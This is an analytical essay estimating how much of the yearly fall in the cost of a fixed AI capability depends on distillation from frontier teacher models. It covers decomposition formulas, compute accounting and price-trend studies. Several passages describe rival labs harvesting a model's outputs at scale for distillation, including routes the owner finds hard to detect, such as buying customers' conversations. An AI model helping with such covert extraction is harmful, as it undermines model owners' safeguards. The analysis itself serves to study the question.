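# Estimating how much of the falling cost of a fixed AI capability depends on frontier teacher models

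## What is getting cheaper, and how a stronger model can help

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers spend heavily to train these models and then sell their use by the token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of getting a given quality of work from them fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Better chips explain part of the fall, and better algorithms and training data explain more. Another contributor is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model (the student) to imitate a stronger one (the teacher).

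That contribution is hard to see in the published figures. Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into hardware, competition between sellers and algorithmic progress, and in a footnote they include distillation and better training data in algorithmic progress. It remains unclear how much of the decline depends on teachers, and in particular on frontier teachers, which are among the most capable models in existence when the student is trained.

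### Holding a capability fixed

Researchers measure the cost of a fixed AI capability by picking a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and finding the price of the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Tracking the price of a single model would miss most of what happens. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices and found that a model's price barely changes once it is on sale. Improvement comes with new models, which enter the market at prices close to those of the models they surpass.

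A benchmark score is only a proxy for capability, and a less reliable one for distilled models. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, warns that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle overall. For instance, OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A distilled model that matches an older model's score may therefore be less useful than the older model. If so, the measured fall in cost is too large, and nobody has a good estimate of the error.

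Three different costs go by the name of "the cost of AI".

The price per token is what a seller charges, normally quoted per million tokens. Zhu averages the posted input and output prices, weighting them three to one. These prices are easy to collect, but they include the seller's profit margin, so competition alone can push them down. Gundlach and colleagues therefore also run their estimates on only open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model and sell access to it, which leaves little room for a markup.

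*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, calculates the price per completed task as C = p × T / A, where p is the price per token, T the number of tokens the model uses on a problem and A the share of problems it gets right. A model that fails half the time therefore costs twice as much per correct answer as per attempt. T depends heavily on the kind of work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agentic coding tasks, which take many steps and repeatedly feed the same material back into the model, used on average about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning question.

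Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a developer uses to produce a model with a given capability. An essay by Epoch AI on software progress counts a method as better if it reaches the same capability with less training compute. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is ten.

These costs can move at different speeds, or even in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini on its high reasoning setting needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low setting reached the same score with about 5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold. Since the token count fell almost ninefold, the price per token must have nearly tripled, even as the result became cheaper. The comparison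 doesn't show which model took more compute to train.

Training compute can also fall much more than the cost of use. DistilBERT, an early student of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The cost of running a model rises roughly with its parameters, so DistilBERT was perhaps 40% cheaper to run. But the 3% figure leaves out the compute Google used to train BERT. Epoch AI points out in its discussion of DistilBERT that researchers typically count only the small model's compute. The apparent efficiency gain therefore depends partly on training that someone else paid for.

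### Where a teacher enters

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns language and general knowledge by predicting the next token across a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then makes the model useful. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rewarding the model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Many developers add a "midtraining" phase between pretraining and post-training, using carefully chosen material that often includes worked reasoning. American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

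A teacher model can contribute at either stage, through six routes that differ in how easily an outsider could detect them. The teacher's owner can search its request logs, but everyone else has only the finished student model and whatever its developer publishes.

The oldest route uses the teacher's probabilities. Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* traces it to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, who wanted to compress a cumbersome group of image classifiers into a single model. A classifier might give a picture a 30% chance of containing a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. A student trained on all four numbers learns that dogs look more like cats than like cars, which it couldn't learn from the label "dog" alone. With a language model, the numbers are the probabilities of each possible next token. A developer needs access to the teacher's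 inner workings to get them, so an outsider can mostly rule out this route when the teacher is a rival's closed model. When the developer owns the teacher or has downloaded it, an outsider could learn that this route was used only from the developer's own account.

A developer needs no such access to train on written answers. It sends the teacher questions, keeps the good replies and trains the student on them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describes several such cases. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The teacher's reasoning is more useful for training than its final answer.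 Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning. OpenAI hides that reasoning by default, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes.

Written answers leave more evidence than any other route. A student that learns to predict a teacher's text also picks up its phrasing, which is how Lambert explains why some Chinese models output "Claude" when a user asks for their name. The Hindustan Times article also reports a measurable resemblance between Chinese and American models. But a resemblance doesn't show how much of the student's ability came from the teacher. The teacher's owner is better placed to investigate. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it had caught the Chinese developer MiniMax collecting more than 13 million exchanges before MiniMax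 released the model it was training on them, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Even an owner can miss a lot, though. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls the purchase of other people's conversations with a model an elusive vector, because the requests come from ordinary customers.

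In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to produce it. Training moves the student towards higher scores. Lambert describes post-training as increasingly dependent on a version with several teachers at once. Because the student trains on its own text, it would probably pick up fewer of the teacher's mannerisms, leaving less evidence of the teacher for outsiders to find. The scores are again probabilities, which favours teachers that the developer can run on its own machines.

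A teacher can also filter or grade training material. It scores web pages or finished answers, and the developer keeps those that score well. According to the Straits Times, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. The article does not identify which model or tool did the scoring. During reinforcement learning, a grader can score answers to questions that have no simple right answer, in place of an automatic check. Lambert doubts that frontier models add much there, because graders are messy and the strongest models cost too much to run at that volume. Outsiders can hardly detect this use of a teacher, because a page that passes a filter is still word for word what its human author wrote. If the grader belongs to a rival, though, the rival's logs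 may show the requests.

Developers use rewriting mainly in pretraining. A model turns rough web pages into cleaner prose, or into questions with answers, and the developer trains on the new version. This is one form of synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written or rewritten. The Epoch AI essay describes a general move from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data, and cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example. Outsiders mostly have to guess how much the leading companies do this, unless a company reports it. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra strongly suspects that Western labs feed the output of their own earlier models into pretraining, but claims no inside knowledge.

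Finally, some teaching happens by accident. People post chatbot output online, and a developer who gathers recent web text gathers that too, without sending a request to the model that wrote it. Microsoft deliberately trained a recent model to reason from scratch. In the essay, the Zyphra developer doubts that Microsoft can have removed every trace of other models' reasoning from its data, since such text is now all over the internet. In such cases, even the student model's developer can't be certain what the student received from other models. In any experiment on recent web text, a "no teacher" condition therefore means only that no teacher was used deliberately.

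### Whose model it is

Public debate is mostly about developers using a rival's model as the teacher. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to the Hindustan Times article. But a developer can also use its own larger model, as OpenAI seems to have done for its mini models. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes leading Chinese developers distilling many smaller models from their own models of 100 to 700 billion parameters. A leading company's own largest model is also a frontier teacher, and rivals can't cut off access to it.

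Openly available models that are behind the frontier can also serve as teachers. Thinking Machines, an American company, pretrained its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning on synthetic data from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese firm Moonshot. Sequoia Capital gives this example in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's page that argues for legal access to American teachers. Lambert writes that a smaller, unexpected model often teaches best, and that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have had great trouble updating their recipes to use the strongest models. Training on an open model can still depend indirectly on the frontier, because the open model may have learned from a closed one. Sequoia Capital describes such a chain, but its first step, copying from Western models, remains an allegation.

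### Why the share matters

If frontier teachers account for most of the decline in cost, the decline depends on those models continuing to improve and on their owners' willingness to sell access to them. Costs would keep falling without frontier teachers if most of the decline comes from chips and methods that developers devise themselves.

Withholding the best models would have different effects from ceasing to improve them. If companies withheld their best models, they could still use them to train their own cheaper ones, and open-weight models already released would remain available. Outside developers would lose out, mainly on capabilities that no open model has reached yet. If the frontier stopped improving, students could keep catching up with existing teachers for a while, but they would eventually reach limits. *Keeping up with the GPTs* says it would be quite surprising if a student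 a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

Anthropic is already withholding data from distillers and says its countermeasures have cut the amount they collect by 90 to 99%, though it is not sure the effect will last. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and conceded that it was falling behind as a result. The Hindustan Times article reports both statements. It also quotes an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that China's lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation.

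Opinions differ widely on the size of the effect. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* claims that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but Anthropic sells those models and campaigns for export controls. The Zyphra developer's essay argues that teacher data mostly gives reinforcement learning a convenient start, that the large gains come from a model's own attempts, and that DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a model can learn to reason without any such start. The developer also has an interest, since Zyphra distils from other models. All of these judgements concern how far one country's developers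 trail another's, and a lag in months does not convert directly into a share of the yearly fall in cost.

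## How to define the share that is due to teachers

To say how much of the fall in cost is due to teachers, a researcher needs to know what the same capability would have cost without them. Developers don't publish that figure. They train a cheap model with whatever help they can get and have little reason to train it again without that help.

### Splitting the decline

Let C₀ be the lowest cost of reaching a fixed capability at the start of a period and C₁ the lowest cost at the end, with developers free to use teachers at both dates. Let N₀ and N₁ be the lowest costs at the same dates if nobody uses a teacher. The teacher factor is then T₀ = N₀ / C₀ at the start and T₁ = N₁ / C₁ at the end, and the total decline splits into three parts:

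C₀ / C₁ = H × S × (T₁ / T₀)

H, the hardware factor, is how many times cheaper the same computation became. S, the teacher-free software factor, covers every other improvement available to a developer who has no teacher, such as better algorithms and better human-written data. The product of H and S is N₀ / N₁, the decline that would have happened without teachers. The equation is true by definition, so the only difficulty is finding N₀ and N₁.

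H drops out when researchers count training compute in FLOP, because the price of a chip doesn't change the number of operations. If they use posted prices instead, they need a fourth factor for changes in the seller's profit margin.

Each part's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total decline. The teacher share is therefore log(T₁ / T₀) / log(C₀ / C₁).

Suppose the cost of reaching some score falls from $100 to $10, and hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4. At the end of the period, somebody repeats the work without a teacher and reaches the same score for $25, so T₁ = 25 / 10 = 2.5. If nobody used a teacher at the start, T₀ is 1. If teachers already halved the cost at the start, T₀ is 2, and the first model would have cost $200 without one.

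| | No teacher at the start | Teacher worth 2× at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without a teacher, start | $100 | $200 |
| Cost without a teacher, end | $25 | $25 |
| Hardware | 1.4× (15%) | 1.4× (15%) |
| Teacher-free software | 2.9× (46%) | 5.7× (76%) |
| Growth in the teacher factor | 2.5× (40%) | 1.25× (10%) |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. In both columns, losing access to the teacher at the end would raise the cost from $10 to $25. But the teacher share of the decline is 40% in one column and 10% in the other, because the share depends on how much the teacher's help has grown. The share would be negative if teachers had been worth 3× at the start. A large teacher share is therefore not the same as a heavy dependence on teachers.

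Logarithms are needed because the parts multiply. If the teacher's share were measured in dollars, it would depend on which part was counted first. Counted last, the teacher lowers the cost from $25 to $10, which is 17% of the $90 saved. Counted first, it lowers the cost from $100 to $40, which is 67%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also measured a share in logarithms. It credited the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with a sevenfold saving in compute out of roughly 20,000-fold overall, and put the transformer's share at log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%.

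The $25 has to be the cost of the best recipe without a teacher, not the cost of the $10 recipe with the teacher's data removed. A developer without a teacher would spend the money differently, perhaps on more reinforcement learning or on human experts. An ablation that removes only the teacher's data therefore tends to overestimate both N₁ and the teacher share.

Separating the effect of frontier teachers from that of other teachers takes one more training run. Suppose the developer in the first column could have reached the score for $14 with an older open-weight model as the teacher. The 2.5× then splits into a factor of 25 / 14, or about 1.8×, for having any teacher and a factor of 14 / 10, or 1.4×, for having a frontier one. Of the 40% due to teachers, about 25 percentage points would remain if developers lost the frontier models but kept the older ones.

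### One-time and continuing gains

In February 2026 the blogger Steven Byrnes, who stresses that he is no expert on training language models, argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason running costs fall. A commenter objected that distillation gives a large gain only once, when developers first adopt it. The commenter presumed that Google's small, cheap Gemini Flash model improved between versions 2.5 and 3 by about as much as the larger Gemini Pro did. On that view, distillation keeps Flash a constant distance behind Pro, and only a better method of distillation would count as new progress.

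Byrnes answered that distilling a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Opus into a model with 50 billion parameters should give a better model than distilling an older version into one of the same size. Alice might then distil the older Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters, while Bob distils the newer one into a model with 40 billion and gets the same benchmark scores. Bob's model would be about 2.5 times cheaper to run. The cost of reaching any given score therefore keeps falling as long as the teachers keep improving.

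In terms of the formula, the commenter claims that T₁ / T₀ is about 1, and Byrnes claims that it is well above 1. Neither example shows who is right, because neither includes a small model trained without a teacher. Suppose that in Alice's day such a model needed 250 billion parameters to get the same scores, which makes the teacher factor 2.5. If better methods had cut that to 100 billion by Bob's day, the teacher factor would still be 2.5 and the teacher share would be zero. If a teacher-free model still needed 250 billion, the teacher factor would have grown to 6.25, and teachers would account for the entire fall.

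The commenter would therefore have to show that small models trained without teachers have improved as fast as distilled ones. The Gemini comparison can't show that, because it compares a student with its presumed teacher. Byrnes would have to show that a newer teacher produces a better student when the student model and training method stay the same, and that models trained without teachers improved more slowly over the same period.

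The size of the teacher factor depends largely on why the frontier models got better. If they improved through methods that also work on small models, a developer could apply those methods directly and N would fall along with C. If they improved mainly because companies made them larger, a small model could get the benefit only through a teacher, and the teacher factor would grow. The commenter later accepted that distillation into a model of fixed size seems to measure "largely data-related improvements", but wondered whether training on a teacher's reasoning should count as an algorithmic gain instead. That label doesn't affect the teacher share, because an improvement counts toward that share if a developer couldn't have had it at the same cost without a teacher.

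Researchers have tested the first half of what Byrnes needs, with mixed results. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student of 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers, using the teachers' probabilities. Better teachers generally helped more, but only up to a point. The strongest, with 8 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training, raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 2.8% over ordinary training. A teacher no larger than the student, trained on as many tokens, raised it by 4.3%. On text unlike the training data, the gain from the 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 8.9% after 100 billion tokens of teacher training and fell to 7.2% at 300 billion.

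In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal in a larger set of pretraining experiments and called it the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for the student to imitate, and eventually the student does worse than it would with a weaker teacher. The best teacher for a large student is stronger than the best one for a small student, so the gains from better teachers should run out first when student size is fixed, as Byrnes assumes.

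Results are also mixed when students learn from written reasoning. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B, a much smaller teacher. The pattern is more regular within a single family of models. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), a student with 1.5 billion parameters learned more from a 32-billion-parameter teacher than from 14- and 7-billion-parameter teachers in the same family, but it learned less from QwQ-32B, which is about the same size as the best teacher. *ForkLeft* (2026) has the result most favourable to Byrnes. Its students were diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, and they gained more with every step up in teacher strength. A student with 8 billion parameters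 gained 1.5 percentage points from the weaker of its two teachers and 3.2 from the stronger, and the gains had not levelled off at the strongest teacher tested.

All of these students and most of the teachers are far smaller than commercial models, and none of the experiments tracks a teacher factor over time. But they show that Byrnes's premise can fail. Even when it does, a stronger teacher doesn't raise costs, because a developer can keep using the older one. When a student of a given size can learn no more from better teachers, the teacher factor stops growing at that size, so teachers stop contributing to any further decline in cost.

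### When the gains depend on each other

The formula measures the teacher's value with all the newest methods already in place. That choice matters when a teacher and a method are worth more together than apart.

Suppose that reaching a score costs 100 without a new training method or a teacher, 50 with either one alone, and 10 with both. Adding the teacher first cuts the cost from 100 to 50, a factor of 2. Adding it after the new method cuts the cost from 50 to 10, a factor of 5. On a log scale, the teacher's share of the total reduction is 30% in the first case and 70% in the second, and no further measurement could show that either share is wrong. The difference between the two shares is a joint gain that neither the method nor the teacher produces alone.

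A common way to divide such a gain is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A factor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the factors could have arrived. Here there are only two orders, so the teacher's share is the average of 30% and 70%, which is 50%, or a factor of √10 (about 3.2×). The method's share is the same. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition between algorithms, compute and data, because the effects in their model don't simply add up. Ho and colleagues did the same for language models.

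The average treats all factors equally, but it depends on how the researcher groups them. If the new method consists of two inventions that work only together, counting them separately gives six possible orders and lowers the teacher's share from 50% to 43%, although no cost has changed. A Shapley value also doesn't predict what would happen if teachers disappeared. In this example, a developer who has the new method and loses the teacher pays five times as much, regardless of the teacher's share.

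Gains can also overlap instead of reinforcing each other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several improvements to small language models one at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but the improvements together gave only 7.9×. To divide a combined gain, the paper multiplies the logarithm of each separate gain by the same factor, chosen so that the product of the adjusted gains equals the combined gain. With these two totals, an improvement that measured 2× on its own would be credited with about 1.6×. This method needs far fewer training runs than a Shapley value, which requires testing every combination, but it assumes that all the improvements overlap to the same degree.

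Nobody has measured whether teachers mostly reinforce other methods or overlap with them, and there are reasons to expect both. A model that learns to reason by trial and error needs a teacher's worked answers less, but a teacher can write the problems for that training. Another argument in the comments under Byrnes's post is that training tasks written by people would have been useless before anyone invented reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Tasks written by a teacher would likewise contribute nothing if added before the other methods and a great deal if added after them.

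### Whose compute counts

Training a teacher usually takes far more compute than using it to produce data for a student. By Epoch AI's count, the Chinese company DeepSeek taught smaller models with about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, each some 5,000 tokens long, or roughly 4 billion tokens in total. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each of these active parameters. Generating the examples therefore took about 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion, or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 13,000 times as much.

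Marginal accounting charges the student only for the tokens that the teacher produced for it. Full accounting also includes the teacher's training. Busbridge and colleagues write the total as

compute = student's training + a × teacher's use + b × teacher's training

where a and b are each 0 or 1, depending on whether that cost counts. With both at 0, the teacher is free. With only a at 1, it already exists and the developer pays to run it. With only b at 1, the developer trains a teacher but stores its predictions for use with many students. With both at 1, a single student bears everything.

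Whether teachers save any compute can depend on whether their own training is counted. Busbridge and colleagues found that when the teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain compute budget, which was higher for larger students. When all of the teacher's training compute was counted toward a single student, ordinary training on the same total compute always gave a better model, so the teacher factor in that case is below 1.

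However, a teacher such as R1 has many students, and people also use it directly. If each student saved its developer 4 × 10²² FLOP, a hundred students would together save as much compute as it took to train R1. How to divide R1's training compute among its students and its ordinary users is a matter of convention.

Marginal accounting is suited to estimating what a developer has to spend today. A forecast based on it leaves out the cost of training the better teachers needed for the teacher factor to keep growing.

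Researchers sometimes leave out the student's own earlier training as well. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, a study from the computer maker Lenovo, Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) claim that creating a distilled model with 8 billion parameters is more than 2,000 times as compute-efficient as training its ordinary counterpart. They compare 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from scratch with 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the distilled version. But the distilled version starts from a Qwen3-8B that Alibaba has already pretrained. With that training included, it takes 0.05% more compute than the ordinary model, and the extra compute improves its performance. Calculating a teacher factor from this would require knowing how much compute it takes to reach the same performance without the teacher.

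The paper's estimate of the teacher's compute is also uncertain. It uses 750 tokens per example, where Epoch AI assumes 5,000, and counts all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters instead of only the active ones. The first difference lowers the estimate and the second raises it, so the result is 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁰.

Researchers often multiply a developer's training compute by its compute-equivalent gain and call the result "effective compute", so that 10²⁵ FLOP with a tenfold gain counts as 10²⁶. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that this measure partly breaks down for distilled models. If nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, but it doesn't let a developer use 10²⁵ FLOP to go beyond them, because no teacher has more advanced capabilities to pass on.

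The teacher factor therefore varies with the capability. For a new capability it should be close to 1, though perhaps slightly above, since Lu and Liu found small gains even from teachers no stronger than the student. It can rise once stronger teachers exist. If a researcher starts tracking the cost of reaching a score on the day a model first reaches it, the measured decline will include most of the gain from having a teacher, even if the commenter is right that this gain comes only once. A researcher who starts a year later may miss much of that gain. The two columns of the table could describe the same capability, tracked from different dates.

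### When the version without a teacher fails

If the teacher-free run never reaches the score, N₁ remains unknown, but the amount spent gives a lower bound. Suppose the developer gives up after spending $60 in the case with no teacher at the start. Then N₁ is more than $60, the teacher factor is more than 6, and the teacher share is more than 78%.

N₁ also has an upper bound. At the start of the period, somebody reached this score without a teacher for $100, and the same recipe would cost about $71 on the newer hardware, so N₁ can't be higher than that. The teacher factor is therefore at most 7.1 and the teacher share at most 85%, which is all of the decline not due to hardware. For the cost of running a model, the teacher itself may give a tighter limit. If it has the capability and its developer trained it without a teacher, using it directly is a teacher-free option, so N₁ can't exceed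 what that costs.

These upper bounds no longer apply if the first model to reach the capability also had a teacher. N₀ is then unknown along with N₁, and a failed run at the end gives no information about how much the teacher factor has grown, because it might have been just as large at the start. This will be common for recent models, because the web text they train on already contains chatbot output.

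A failed run also doesn't prove that the capability is out of reach. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always caught up with distillation, for a student of the same size, given enough data and compute. They measured how well models with up to 12.6 billion parameters predict English web text, so the result may not carry over to hard reasoning problems. Where it holds, a small model trained without a teacher can match a distilled one and cost no more to run, if its developer spends enough on training. The teacher factor for running costs then depends on the training budget, and with an unlimited budget it would be 1. A comparison of running costs therefore has to fix that budget in advance or add part of the training cost to each use of the model.

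## Estimates from trends in price and training compute

Nobody records what a capability would have cost without a teacher model, so researchers who study trends measure how fast the actual cost fell and divide out the causes they can estimate separately. The remainder should include whatever teachers contributed, so it is a rough upper bound on the teacher share, but it gives little information about how far below that bound the share lies.

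### From posted prices to a threefold residual

To build their price series, Gundlach and colleagues used Internet Archive copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models and their prices. They recorded each model's lowest input and output price at various dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, taken from Epoch AI's records. This gives the cost of running the whole benchmark, so a model that reasons at great length looks expensive even if its tokens are cheap.

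They did this for GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices from 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices from 19 models. For each benchmark they fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. With t in years, β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

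The main results exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. This restriction suits the question of fixed capability, but it makes the price decline look faster. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 5.3× a year with the restriction and 3.8× without it.

To get from the total to the residual, Gundlach and colleagues first repeat the estimate on open-weight models alone, and treat the difference between the two trends as the effect of shrinking profit margins. They then divide the open-weight trend by 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 to remove the fall in hardware costs, which they put at 30% a year.

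| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, hardware divided out | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Residual as a share of the total (log scale) | 70% | 48% |

A decline in cost of about 3× a year remains on both tests. Gundlach and colleagues call this algorithmic progress, which by their definition can include distillation. If improvements that need no teacher didn't raise costs, teachers can account for at most the decline shown in the bottom row.

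These ceilings are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the residual runs from 1.5× to 6.8× on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4× to 7.9× on the mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified, the data are too sparse to establish that prices fell at all. If the beaten models stay in the sample, the open-weight residual on GPQA Diamond drops to 0.85×, which would mean that costs rose slightly after accounting for cheaper hardware.

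The hardware step may also be slightly off. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI page whose title gives the improvement in performance per dollar as around 30% a year, which would cut costs by 23%, not 30%. Dividing by 1.3 instead of 1.43 would raise the residual to about 3.5×. They also cite, as a similar result, a separate study that found a 3.1× gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant, but that is only about 1.8× a year.

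A bigger problem is that the open-weight step could remove some of the teachers' contribution. Companies with closed models can distil from their own best models with full access to their output probabilities. If that makes their small models improve faster than open ones, the method wrongly attributes the difference to competition. The difference is 2.5× a year on the mathematics test, so the true ceiling for that test could be well above 48%. Gundlach and colleagues claim only that the difference reflects non-technical causes "to some extent". Their best evidence for competition is a sudden drop in the prices of closed models scoring between 40 and 60% on GPQA Diamond that open models didn't match.

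They also split the GPQA Diamond data by score and found that prices fell by 31× a year for the highest scores but only 1.7× for the lowest. They suggest that high-scoring models may have benefited more from distillation, or from mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Distillation would produce this pattern because the teacher factor has the most room to grow while a capability is new. But the same pattern would appear if the first models to reach a high score were inefficient or had high launch prices.

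### How much of the residual is distillation?

Byrnes attributes most of the 3.2× residual to distillation from steadily improving teachers. If "most" means more than half on a log scale, this distillation contributed a factor of more than √3.2, or about 1.8×, a year. Its share of the total decline would then be at least 35% on GPQA Diamond and 24% on the mathematics test.

Byrnes has no measurement of this. He argues partly that the alternatives are limited, because engineering gains, such as those from storing numbers at lower precision, eventually reach a ceiling. That is a good argument against such gains lasting for a decade, but the price data cover only 19 months. He guesses that engineers might still find a further 3× gain many months after a system's first version. He was referring to training, though some of the same techniques also make models cheaper to run. A single 3× gain over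 19 months comes to 2× a year, which would be more than half of the residual.

Mixture-of-experts designs, which don't require a teacher, may also explain part of the falling cost. Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models available in November 2025 and found that these designs gave the best value at moderate and high cost. Conventional models stopped improving at an error rate of about 40% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers don't attribute the whole difference to the design, because mixture-of-experts models tend to be newer and have often had better data and training.

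One result does favour Byrnes, at least on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best GPQA Diamond scores rose 48% faster than scores at a constant cost per test, measured in logits. The difference was only 14% on the mathematics test and 12% on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the frontier's progress on science questions therefore came with higher spending, not from methods that a cheap model could use directly, which leaves more for a cheap model to learn from a teacher. However, some of that spending went on longer reasoning, which a small model can also do. If teachers were the main cause, one might also expect a larger residual on GPQA Diamond than on the mathematics test, but the two are almost equal. This counts only slightly against Byrnes because the intervals are so wide.

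### Changing the window

The price trend also depends on what researchers average and when they start. Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest models, while Zhu estimates how the price of a given capability changed across all models on sale. Zhu relates each model's log price to the month and to a capability score built from 64 benchmarks, fits this relationship in overlapping 13-month windows, and chains the monthly changes together.

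Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year (0.51 in natural logs). Two of the 18 months account for half of the decline, and the price did not fall over the last seven.

The result per completed task is much less clear. Zhu multiplies each price by the number of output tokens the model uses on a fixed set of tests, and gets three different answers:

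| Method | Period | Yearly change in price per task |
|---|---|---|
| One regression over all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | up 36% |
| Windows of 7 months | September 2025 to July 2026 | up 120% |
| Windows of 13 months | March 2026 to July 2026 | down 38% |

All three 95% intervals include zero. An earlier version of the paper reported that the price per task had stopped falling, but Zhu has withdrawn that result. The periods differ because a longer window needs more data before it yields its first monthly change. The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months.

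This doesn't contradict the finding that the cheapest way of reaching a score became several times cheaper each year. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance has become about 13 times cheaper each year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so they can't be used to test it. Many distilled models learn to write out long reasoning, which uses more tokens, so calculating the teacher's share from token prices would attribute savings to the teacher that buyers don't get.

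### The training compute behind a fixed score

Measuring training compute in FLOP keeps profit margins and hardware prices out of the estimate. The fastest estimated rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He set thresholds on the index at 5, 10, 15 and so on. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year. A mean weighted by his own judgement gives 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

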